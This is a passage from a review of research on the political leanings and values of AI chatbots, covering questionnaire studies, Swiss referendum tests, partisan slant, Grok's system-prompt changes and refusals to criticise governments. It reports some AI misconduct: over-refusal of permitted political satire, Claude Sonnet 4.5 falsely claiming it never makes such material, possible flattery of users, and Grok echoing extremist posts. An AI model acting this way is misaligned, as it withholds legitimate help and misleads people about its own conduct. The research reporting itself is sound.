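Using AI feedback avoids having to recruit people, but somebody still has to choose the standard. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise Anthropic's early method for relying on a short list of principles, drawn partly from the UN's declaration of human rights and partly from AI companies' own work. Under one principle, the AI must prefer the response that a non-Western audience is least likely to find harmful or offensive. The AI then has to predict what such an audience thinks, and it may do so badly, as an Anthropic model did when Durmus and colleagues asked it to answer as a Russian would.

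AI raters may also reward different things than human raters do. Petrova and colleagues cite 2024 research by Li and colleagues, which found that people favour answers that agree with their own stance and are less sensitive to errors, while advanced models put more weight on correctness and harmlessness. Replacing people with AI could therefore make a model more accurate and less prone to agreeing with its users. It could also pass on the AI rater's own leanings, much as reward models keep some of the values of the models they start from. If one company uses another company's model as the rater, its own model might take on the other developer's leanings.

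### Whether representative raters would be enough

A representative pool of raters would probably change a model somewhat, because groups rate the same answers differently and some of those differences carry over into the trained model. But the evidence doesn't show that it would give the model representative values. A religious rater who has to choose between two secular replies can't make the model more religious. A rater who follows the company's instructions is partly expressing the company's judgment, and screening raters for agreement with the company's researchers removes some who would have judged differently.

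Even with varied answers and no instructions, the company would still have to combine the ratings. In the immigration example, the voting rule alone determined which answer won.

Recruitment should matter more once the other limits are gone. Offering raters more varied answers looks like the best place to start, because Zhang and colleagues did it with only a short instruction to one model. A proper test of recruitment, which none of these studies ran, would then give a company's usual raters and a representative pool the same varied answers, instructions and voting rule, and compare the resulting models with a survey of the public.

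It is also unclear whether every rater should count equally. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority, the company might give more weight to raters from that minority. On that view, the fairest pool of raters for a question about disability benefits would have a far larger share of disabled people than the population does. They also suggest giving different groups models that suit them, though such models could still affect people outside those groups.

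## How models act on concrete decisions and in real conversations

Most of the evidence so far comes from questionnaires and other tasks that researchers designed. People ask chatbots for help with a speech, a quarrel or a vote, and rarely ask them to rate how much they agree with a statement. A model's questionnaire answers therefore matter mainly if they predict what it does when people ask for that kind of help.

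### How wording and format change the answers

The political compass test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models had told the models to pick an answer. When they left that instruction out, even the most compliant of their ten models failed to pick one about a quarter of the time, and four models never picked one. In a sample of 100 responses that didn't pick an answer, only 6% were refusals, while 63% gave arguments for both sides. They argue that if a model takes no side by default, the side it takes when forced is poor evidence of its values.

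Slight changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Changes like this reversed its answers on 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall position on the political compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but always stayed on the libertarian left.

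Asking for a blog post or an opinion piece changed the results again. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in the pieces it wrote. It never switched from disagreeing to agreeing, so it may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's values to the setting in which it was tested.

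Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in five more capable models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options in 180 survey questions, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, so reversing the options could be enough to make a model seem to match a different country.

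Models' decisions can be as unstable as their opinions. Khan and colleagues also had models compare job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions tested. Telling the model that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager also significantly changed preferences on three dimensions, though not all the same three.

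Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving people in different countries, and reported that it valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they offered no neutral option, but when they added one, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. The ranking is therefore a poor summary of what GPT-4o would say if asked whether all lives are equal. The forced answers could still matter if an AI system had to decide where to send the only available ambulance.

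### What survives these objections

People also contradict themselves, and *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found that the models it tested were about as consistent as its human participants. The researchers wrote more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics and tested GPT-4o and several open models with 34 to 70 billion parameters. They also gave 165 people questions on disputed American topics. Some answered several versions of the same question, and others answered related questions on one topic. Röttger and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model for their tests of wording, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

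Moore and colleagues also found that models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. Llama 3, for example, was very consistent on women's rights and much less so on euthanasia. So models' answers are least reliable on some of the questions where it matters most whose values they reflect.

The direction of a model's political lean seems more robust than its exact position. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the political compass by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on a variety of political tests. Newer evidence also supports comparing models with each other. *The Invisible Coalition Partner* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores, while the phrasing of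 the prompt explained less than 2%.

That seems to contradict the research cited earlier by Murray-Rust and colleagues, in which framing explained about 90% of the variation. The two studies may have changed different things. Replacing "opinion" with "view" adds no political message, but a frame can, and *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that models respond predictably to such messages.

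Ten models answered questions about ten disputed issues, worded in terms that one side or the other prefers, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". On average, their answers moved 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side whose words the question used. Adding a politically slanted assumption to the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points, although some of that may reflect agreement with the assumption rather than a changed position on the policy.

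Changing only the wording reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. Among the closed models, OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice comparisons, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. A questionnaire is therefore more informative about some models than others. Researchers can probably learn which models lean further left by giving them all the same neutral questions. The distance between a model and the median answer is harder to trust, because it can change with the wording.

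### Swiss referendums

Barmettler, an independent researcher in Zurich, tested whether the political lean that models show on questionnaires carries over to actual policy decisions. Switzerland suits this test because its citizens vote on national proposals several times a year. Before each vote, they receive a government booklet that explains the proposal, and the parties recommend voting yes or no.

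Smartvote is a Swiss website that uses a questionnaire to match voters with candidates. Barmettler put 67 of its policy questions to 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger house of parliament. The models were well to the left of the parliament's centre and agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. They leaned significantly left in nine of 13 policy areas. The exceptions were security, foreign policy, ethics, and democracy and the media.

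Barmettler found no sign that a model's position depended on its country of origin. The models' positions on the left-right axis also varied less than those of politicians within four of the six main parties. This is evidence against a large creator effect on models' positions on Swiss domestic policy. But all the questions were in German and, as in the Swedish study, few covered topics on which Chinese models would be likely to favor China.

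Barmettler then gave nine leading models the booklet summaries for 48 referendums held since 2021 and told them to answer only yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main test, so the results cover eight models. Their agreement with the left fell sharply, and they now agreed most with two parties nearer the middle, the Centre and the liberal FDP. All eight models moved in the same direction (p = 0.008, the lowest possible with eight models).

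Average agreement fell by 37 percentage points for the Social Democrats and 6 points for the FDP. Part of the drop comes from the change of format, because Smartvote's four-point scale gives partial credit for close answers and a yes-or-no vote doesn't. This can lower all the scores, but it doesn't easily explain why the left lost so much more than the FDP.

Barmettler favors the explanation that left-wing parties more often recommend voting for change, so a model that becomes more cautious when given a specific bill will agree with them less, even if its political leanings haven't changed. This fits Grok and Mistral, which voted no on 94% and 83% of the proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. It fits the other models less well, because they voted yes about half the time or more.

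| Model | Yes votes in German | Range of yes votes across four languages | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 46–48% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46–50% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 45–52% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 6–17% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 54–60% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 40–54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54–94% | 58.3% |
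| Mistral Large | 17% | 17–82% | 50.0% |

Mistral usually voted no in German, but in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 speakers, it voted yes on 82% of the questions it answered. It refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as no votes would lower its yes share to about 48%. Llama voted yes 94% of the time in Italian. Two Swiss citizens could therefore get opposite answers from the same model about the same bill if they asked in different languages.

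### Whether the models remembered the results

On a yes-or-no question, the majority's answer is also the median answer, so comparing models' answers with Swiss referendum results directly tests whether they match the median voter. Agreement ranged from 60.4% for Grok to 97.9% (47 of 48 results) for GPT-5.4. At face value, GPT-5.4's answers almost always match the median voter's.

More likely, the results were in GPT-5.4's training data. Swiss voters decided eight of the 48 referendums by less than three percentage points. GPT-5.4 matched all but one of the 48 results, including at least seven of those eight. A short summary of a bill gives little basis for predicting such a close vote. A model that had memorized the results would also give the same answer in every language, as GPT-5.4 nearly always did.

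To test whether the models were recalling results, Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release. Agreement fell from 80% to 75% for Command A, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, and from 75% to 62.5% for Llama. Neither drop is statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so the test could have missed even a large effect of memory. The paper gives no such figures for GPT-5.4, the model most likely to have memorized the results. Llama and Mistral answered inconsistently across languages, which is better evidence that those two weren't simply repeating results.

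Memory of the referendum results could by itself make GPT-5.4 look centrist. Barmettler argues that memory couldn't explain the move towards the centre, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party a vote agrees with. But a model that always votes with the winner agrees with each party exactly as often as that party wins, and parties near the middle usually win more often than parties at either end. If a centre party backed the winning side in 40 of the 48 referendums and a left-wing party did so in 24, a model that repeated the results would agree with the centre party 83% of the time and the left-wing party 50% of the time, whatever its own leanings.

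Grok's 60.4% is also less informative than it looks. GPT-5.4 voted yes on 23 proposals and got one result wrong, so voters must have approved either 22 or 24 proposals in total. A model that always voted no would have matched between 50% and 54% of the results, not much less than Grok.

The most likely explanation for GPT-5.4's votes is therefore memory, while Grok's and Mistral's votes most likely reflect a habit of voting no. The other five models also moved towards the centre, which is some evidence that a left-wing lean on a questionnaire needn't carry over to decisions about specific bills. Asking models about referendums before they take place would be a much better test.

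### Claude's values in ordinary conversations

Anthropic can see what people ask Claude in private and how it replies, which outside researchers usually can't. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply depended largely on judgment and not just on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and list the values in each one.

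The researchers counted any consideration about what is good or important as a value if it seemed to guide a reply. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't match its description and Claude suggested that they reshape the role themselves, the reply would count as valuing personal agency. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time.

The analysis found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Other values depended on the subject. Claude tended to emphasise healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice, and historical accuracy when discussing controversial events.

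These values describe a conscientious assistant more than a moral or political outlook. They look very different from the preference for excitement and power that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in many leading models using survey questions, though the models and methods also differed. Huang and colleagues point out that the values also fit Anthropic's stated aim of making Claude helpful, honest and harmless. That suggests the company's training goals carry over into use, but nobody can tell how much of the pattern is specific to Anthropic without the same analysis of a rival's model. These labels also don't show how close Claude is to the median human on immigration, since an argument for either side can be clear and thorough.

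Huang and colleagues also classified how Claude responded to the values its users expressed. Claude supported those values strongly in 28.2% of all conversations and mildly in 14.5%, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, offered a different perspective in 6.6%, and resisted them mildly in 2.4% and strongly in 3.0%. The remaining conversations contained no clear values to respond to. Excluding those, Claude supported the user's values about two thirds of the time and resisted them about 8% of the time.

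Claude sometimes went further and expressed the same value as the user. It did so in 20.1% of supportive exchanges in which the user had expressed a value, but in only 1.2% of strongly resistant ones. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is a proper response to the user or a form of flattery. Claude mostly resisted strongly when users wanted harmful or unethical content and expressed values such as rule-breaking or moral nihilism.

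The study is dated, since 91% of the conversations involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also used a Claude model to judge another Claude's replies, which may have biased it toward finding helpfulness in them. The study inferred Claude's values from its choices but counted users' values only when users stated them, so the two lists aren't directly comparable.

### Political slant in chatbots' answers

Users can also judge which way chatbots' answers lean. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies, then asked Americans to compare the answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people.

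*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's surprisingly had the second largest. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

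Because Democrats agreed, the result is harder to dismiss as Republican suspicion of technology companies. But an answer that seems neutral isn't necessarily the median answer. If 70% of a country supports the death penalty, the median answer is to keep it, but many readers will see that answer as slanted. Hall also warns that accurate answers don't always seem neutral, and vice versa.

Telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted and made people trust them more. The neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance" and "complex".

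In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six newer chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and gave both sides in the other 93%.

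GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so they departed from the American median on that question. The percentages don't show how often models departed from the median overall, because a left-leaning answer can match it when most of the public leans left on the issue. The Decoder adds that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

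In both tests, which were a year apart and used different methods, OpenAI's models had the strongest slant and Google's the weakest. Companies therefore seem to have some lasting influence on how one-sided their models are. The task matters too, since GPT mostly wrote balanced texts about Swedish policy proposals. DeepSeek seemed neutral to readers in 2025 but was among the most one-sided in 2026, perhaps because the company released new models in the meantime.

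Results for Grok also vary. In the *Post*'s test it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, and its position on transgender rights was exclusively right-leaning, but it still leaned left more often than right. A month earlier, the company Forum AI tested Grok on more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. Grok may lean differently on news than on policy, or the two tests may have used different standards to separate bias from balance.

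### What ChatGPT remembers about its users

None of these tests account for differences in what a chatbot tells different users. ChatGPT can draw on a user's past conversations, but most researchers miss this because they query models through software with no user history. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) describes a Princeton University study that used people's own accounts.

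In the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension. The extension used each person's account to ask ChatGPT about candidates, the government's record, how to vote and local election news. The participants had told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT.

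The extension sent ChatGPT every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the two settings would differ somewhat even if memory had no effect. The difference between the two memory-off answers measures this chance variation. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which setting had produced it.

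Turning memory on changed the slant of answers by about 0.1 points more than chance did. On average, answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or slightly less than 0.1 points. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources.

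The analysis is preliminary, and any one user would find an effect this small hard to notice. The true effect may be larger, since ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Across millions of users, small shifts in opposite directions could still give Democrats and Republicans somewhat different accounts of the same election.

The effect is much larger when users state their politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models short biographies of imaginary users before asking survey questions. On a five-point scale, describing the user as liberal instead of conservative moved the answers by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. Real users don't usually introduce themselves this way. ChatGPT had to infer the Princeton participants' politics from old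 conversations, which may explain why its answers moved so little.

### The median and a model that adapts

A model that adapts to each user has no single position to compare with a median. A simple formula shows how the comparison breaks down. Let x be a user's position on an issue, d the model's default answer and k a number from 0 to 1 for how far the model moves towards the user. The answer the user gets is then

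(1 − k)d + kx

Suppose the median user is at 3 on a five-point scale, the model's default is 4, and k is the fraction of the distance the model moves from its default toward each user's view. If k is 0, everyone gets 4, one point from the median. If k is 0.5, a user at 1 gets 2.5, a user at 3 gets 3.5 and a user at 5 gets 4.5. If k is 1, everyone gets their own view back. That model would earn a perfect value alignment score with every user and match the median of its users exactly, despite having no view of its own.

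Most of the studies described so far try to measure d. If k is as small as the Princeton results suggest, d is still a good guide to what ChatGPT's users read, and comparing it with the public's median answer makes sense. If k grows as chatbots remember more, d will matter less, and researchers will also need to measure how far answers move and for whom. Averaging the answers people receive wouldn't solve the problem, because when k is large that average mostly reflects who uses the product.

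Personalisation would give users more influence over a model's values, as the theory of competition between AI providers predicted, but it wouldn't remove the developer's. The company decides how much the model remembers and how far it adapts. Claude's strong resistance to some users shows that a model can support most people's values and still keep its own position on a few issues. A developer's influence on a highly adaptive model might be easiest to find in the answers that stay the same whoever is asking.

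## Cases in which owners and governments set a model's positions

Researchers rarely know what answers a company wanted its model to give. In a few cases, though, an owner has announced how a model should change, or a government has set rules for what models may output. These cases show how far a deliberate choice can move a model's answers.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Elon Musk describes Grok as politically neutral and truth-seeking, but he has often complained that its answers are too "woke". His company, xAI, can respond by editing the public chatbot's system prompt, a change that takes effect at once and needs no retraining.

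The *New York Times* tested these edits by putting 41 political questions to Grok under xAI's system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. With the 16 May 2025 prompt, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". By 6 July the prompt included an instruction to give politically incorrect answers, and Grok associated the left with more violent incidents.

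By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times* (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these instructions, answered more neutrally, much as ChatGPT and Gemini did. The public chatbot's slant at that time therefore seems to have come largely from its instructions rather than its training.

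An instruction can influence a model's political positions without naming a party. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI told Grok to assume some information from the media was biased. Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

Some edits to Grok's prompt went badly wrong. In May 2025 an xAI employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the change. On 7 July an update brought back some old instructions, and Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI tested the instructions and blamed a few lines for leading Grok to echo extremist users. The lines told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect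 the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline and removed them.

xAI had an interest in blaming outdated code, but the explanation is plausible, and Musk gained nothing from the episode. A week later, xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. It had reversed the embarrassing result but kept the broader aim.

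### Grok's searches for Musk's opinions

Grok has also consulted its owner's views without any known instruction to do so. In *Grok*, a post on a programming blog, Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched Musk's social network, X, for his posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

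Willison found no instruction in the system prompt for Grok to consult Musk. He guessed that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, and so looked for Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. xAI later gave much the same explanation and added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If they are right, this was a creator effect that nobody at the company had planned. When Willison changed one word in the question, asking whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

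### Grok in 2026

Later tests suggest that Grok still differs from other models, mainly on certain topics. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 political role-plays, such as a dispute over a union at work. AI judges scored the responses from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8. Grok's answers varied so much between scenarios that its average was not significantly different from zero. But zero may be the wrong baseline, because the judges gave a deliberately balanced text a score of 15.5. Grok scored about 23 points to the right of that text, and Llama, the most liberal model, scored about as far to the left.

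In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk and then asked six AI systems about topics such as abortion. The older Grok 3 adapted its abortion answers to both liberals and conservatives. Grok 4.3 still did so for conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. An average score would not reveal this change, and the experiment can't show whether xAI intended it.

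On other subjects, Grok is less distinctive. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) finds that Grok 4.3 was more willing than a small GPT model to support pro-Israel positions, but that both leaned towards Ukraine in its war with Russia. In the Swedish results from Bruinsma and colleagues, Grok's difference from the other models also depended on the topic.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes, offers a test of whether the model favours Musk's political allies. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. They scored each sentence by taking a classifier's estimate of the probability that its author supported conservatives and subtracting the probability that the author supported liberals. On average, Republicans' biographies scored 0.125 higher on Grokipedia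 than on Wikipedia, while Democrats' scored no differently. On both sites, politicians with more conservative voting records had more conservative-sounding biographies, but the relationship was twice as steep on Grokipedia.

Grokipedia therefore tended to move strong liberals' biographies to the left and strong conservatives' to the right. It would also move the biography of a politician in the middle of the scale 0.067 to the right, about half as far as the average Republican's. Musk's political action committee had spent heavily on the races of 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies moved 0.172 to the right, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without its money, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The classifier can't distinguish between an author who agrees with a politician and one who describes the politician's views in detail.

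### Why an "anti-woke" model still leans left

Even so, in the *Washington Post* test Grok gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones. Musk offered one explanation in a July 2025 post that Maginative reproduces, complaining that the internet holds far more left-wing than right-wing text and adding, "The right doesn't write very much!" The training data that Ceron and colleagues examined also contained more left-wing than right-wing text. The Decoder suggests that Grok may also have learned from other chatbots' output.

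Musk has tried to change the training text too. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that he asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. A few thousand such replies would add little to the pre-training text, but they could matter more as fine-tuning examples.

The testing method may also have affected the results. Schaul (2026) explains in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that the *Post* reached each model through its programming interface and supplied its own system prompt. Any slant that xAI adds through the public chatbot's instructions would therefore probably not have appeared. But Bruinsma and colleagues also used a programming interface, and Grok still gave conservative answers about migration, so by 2026 some of its conservatism probably came from its training.

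Like Grok, Gab's model Arya is more liberal than its marketing. Gab, a right-wing social network, says that it built Arya on conservative principles. When Brookings gave Arya two political quizzes, the model answered almost every question conservatively, but it changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions when asked again. In the *Post*'s test, it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, or its training may have affected how Arya answers quizzes more than how it discusses policy.

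### Google's pictures of the past

In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew Nazis, America's founders and senators from the 1800s as racially diverse groups. Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training. An image generator trained on web photographs may draw nearly every doctor as a white man. A developer may reasonably want more variety, but Gemini also varied race in pictures of historical groups whose racial makeup is known.

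Conservatives attacked Gemini's pictures as "woke", and within days Google stopped the model from generating images of people. Google's choice had clearly changed what the model produced, and public reaction undid it. But the reaction came from people angry enough to complain, so it is poor evidence of what the median user wanted from pictures of doctors.

### China's rules

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Companies decide how to comply, and they don't always make their models refuse. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model had censored and tried them on DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 refused only 0.48% of them, mostly prompts about the Tiananmen Square massacre. To another 12.92%, it gave a stock answer that praised China and avoided the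 question.

The contrast suggests that R1's own training added much of its censorship. It also exaggerates the difference between the models, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 had censored. A fair comparison would include prompts that V3 censored and R1 answered.

On other subjects, the answers from DeepSeek's models don't reliably match the Chinese government's position. In the *Post*'s test, DeepSeek's answer opposed the death penalty, which China still uses. That fits the idea that companies apply the rules mainly to politically sensitive topics.

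State-controlled media can also influence foreign models by becoming part of their training text. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. Its English answer was that China is not generally considered one, while its Chinese answer was that it depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to change chatbots' answers.

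### Criticism of restrictive governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) reported a similar problem in English. The board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. Five of the places it covered enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

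The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others, though every request came from Australia, where none of these laws applies.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
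| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

DeepSeek's models don't stand out here, so Chinese rules can't be the main explanation. The developers' outlook doesn't explain the pattern well either, since one of Google's models refused nothing and the other refused 30% of requests about restrictive places.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles, and none against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. It sometimes said, falsely, that it never made such material about any political leader. The board warns that the reasons a model gives for refusing are unreliable.

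Local law doesn't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of requests about the other four permissive places. Perhaps the model treats anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive.

A model can refuse to criticise a government without approving of it. Whenever Llama gave a clear answer on whether to support a restrictive government or its leaders, the answer was no. Models were less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, but their answers often mentioned the danger to protesters. Training a model to avoid harm could therefore make it behave as a censor would want, even if nobody at the company sympathised with the censor. The board could not determine the cause, and says that training data, later training and deliberate restrictions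 could all contribute.

### The American order on neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Contracts must require compliance, and companies must provide documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask about training, system prompts, tests for bias and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. A company that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May 2026.

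Supporters argue that the government shouldn't spend public money on software that pushes a political view on officials or citizens. They can point to surveys in which both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in most companies' models. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told the *Post* that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views. The order covers only what the government buys, so companies can still sell partisan chatbots to everyone else. It permits a partisan judgment that the user has asked for or can readily see. Under the guidance, agencies rely mainly on disclosure and should avoid demanding a model's code and weights where they can.

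Critics argue that the order is partisan. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that it counts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideological bias. Brookings adds that the order's examples include unconscious bias and systemic racism, ideas associated with the left. Critics fear that companies will adjust the models everyone uses to please a powerful customer. They also doubt that the method will work. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found that the evidence doesn't consistently support treating system prompts as a reliable control. Officials who inspect a prompt could overestimate their control over the model.

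Companies mostly say they already aim for balance. After the *Post*'s test, Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce its one-sided results, and Anthropic said it tests Claude extensively for political bias. Apart from Grok, the mainstream models that Brookings tested had not moved right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the order, refused to answer political quizzes much more often than its predecessor, but the timing alone doesn't show that the order caused this. GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers in June 2026 suggest that the order had not transformed the models sold to the public, though a version sold to an agency could behave differently.

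The order bans partisan judgments only when developers "intentionally encode" them. Proving intent would be difficult because much of a model's lean may come from training text, or from examples that a company chose for other reasons. The government's concern has since extended beyond its own purchases. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy in July 2026 against companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert calls the premise speculative and thinks the refusals found by the Oversight Board are a more real problem.

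### Narrow changes and broad ones

Owners can change single answers quickly. In July 2025, Grok's answer to what most threatens Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer "idiotic", and according to Brookings, a new version gave low birth rates instead the next day. Moving a model's whole outlook seems harder. When Brookings tested Grok a few months later, it had moved right on the political compass, but a Pew quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal".

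A broad change may still be possible. Graham and colleagues used only 200 examples about economics to shift GPT-4.1's answers on unrelated political topics. Many of the known changes to Grok were edits to its system prompt, which don't alter the trained model. An owner who chose the pre-training text, the examples and the raters with one political aim might change a model's positions much more. Arya's inconsistent answers suggest that doing this without damaging the model takes skill, but Arya comes from a small company with far fewer resources than xAI or Google.

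The known cases are also a biased sample. Gemini's images of Nazis and "MechaHitler" were absurd enough for people to notice, and that attention led the companies to reverse them. Timoneda needed thousands of scripted conversations to study how chatbots treat users with different politics, and found a change in Grok that an ordinary user would probably never see. Outsiders can also catch xAI's edits more easily because it has published its system prompts, while most companies keep theirs secret. Subtle, successful changes are probably more common than the public record suggests.

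## Rules written by companies and trials of public input

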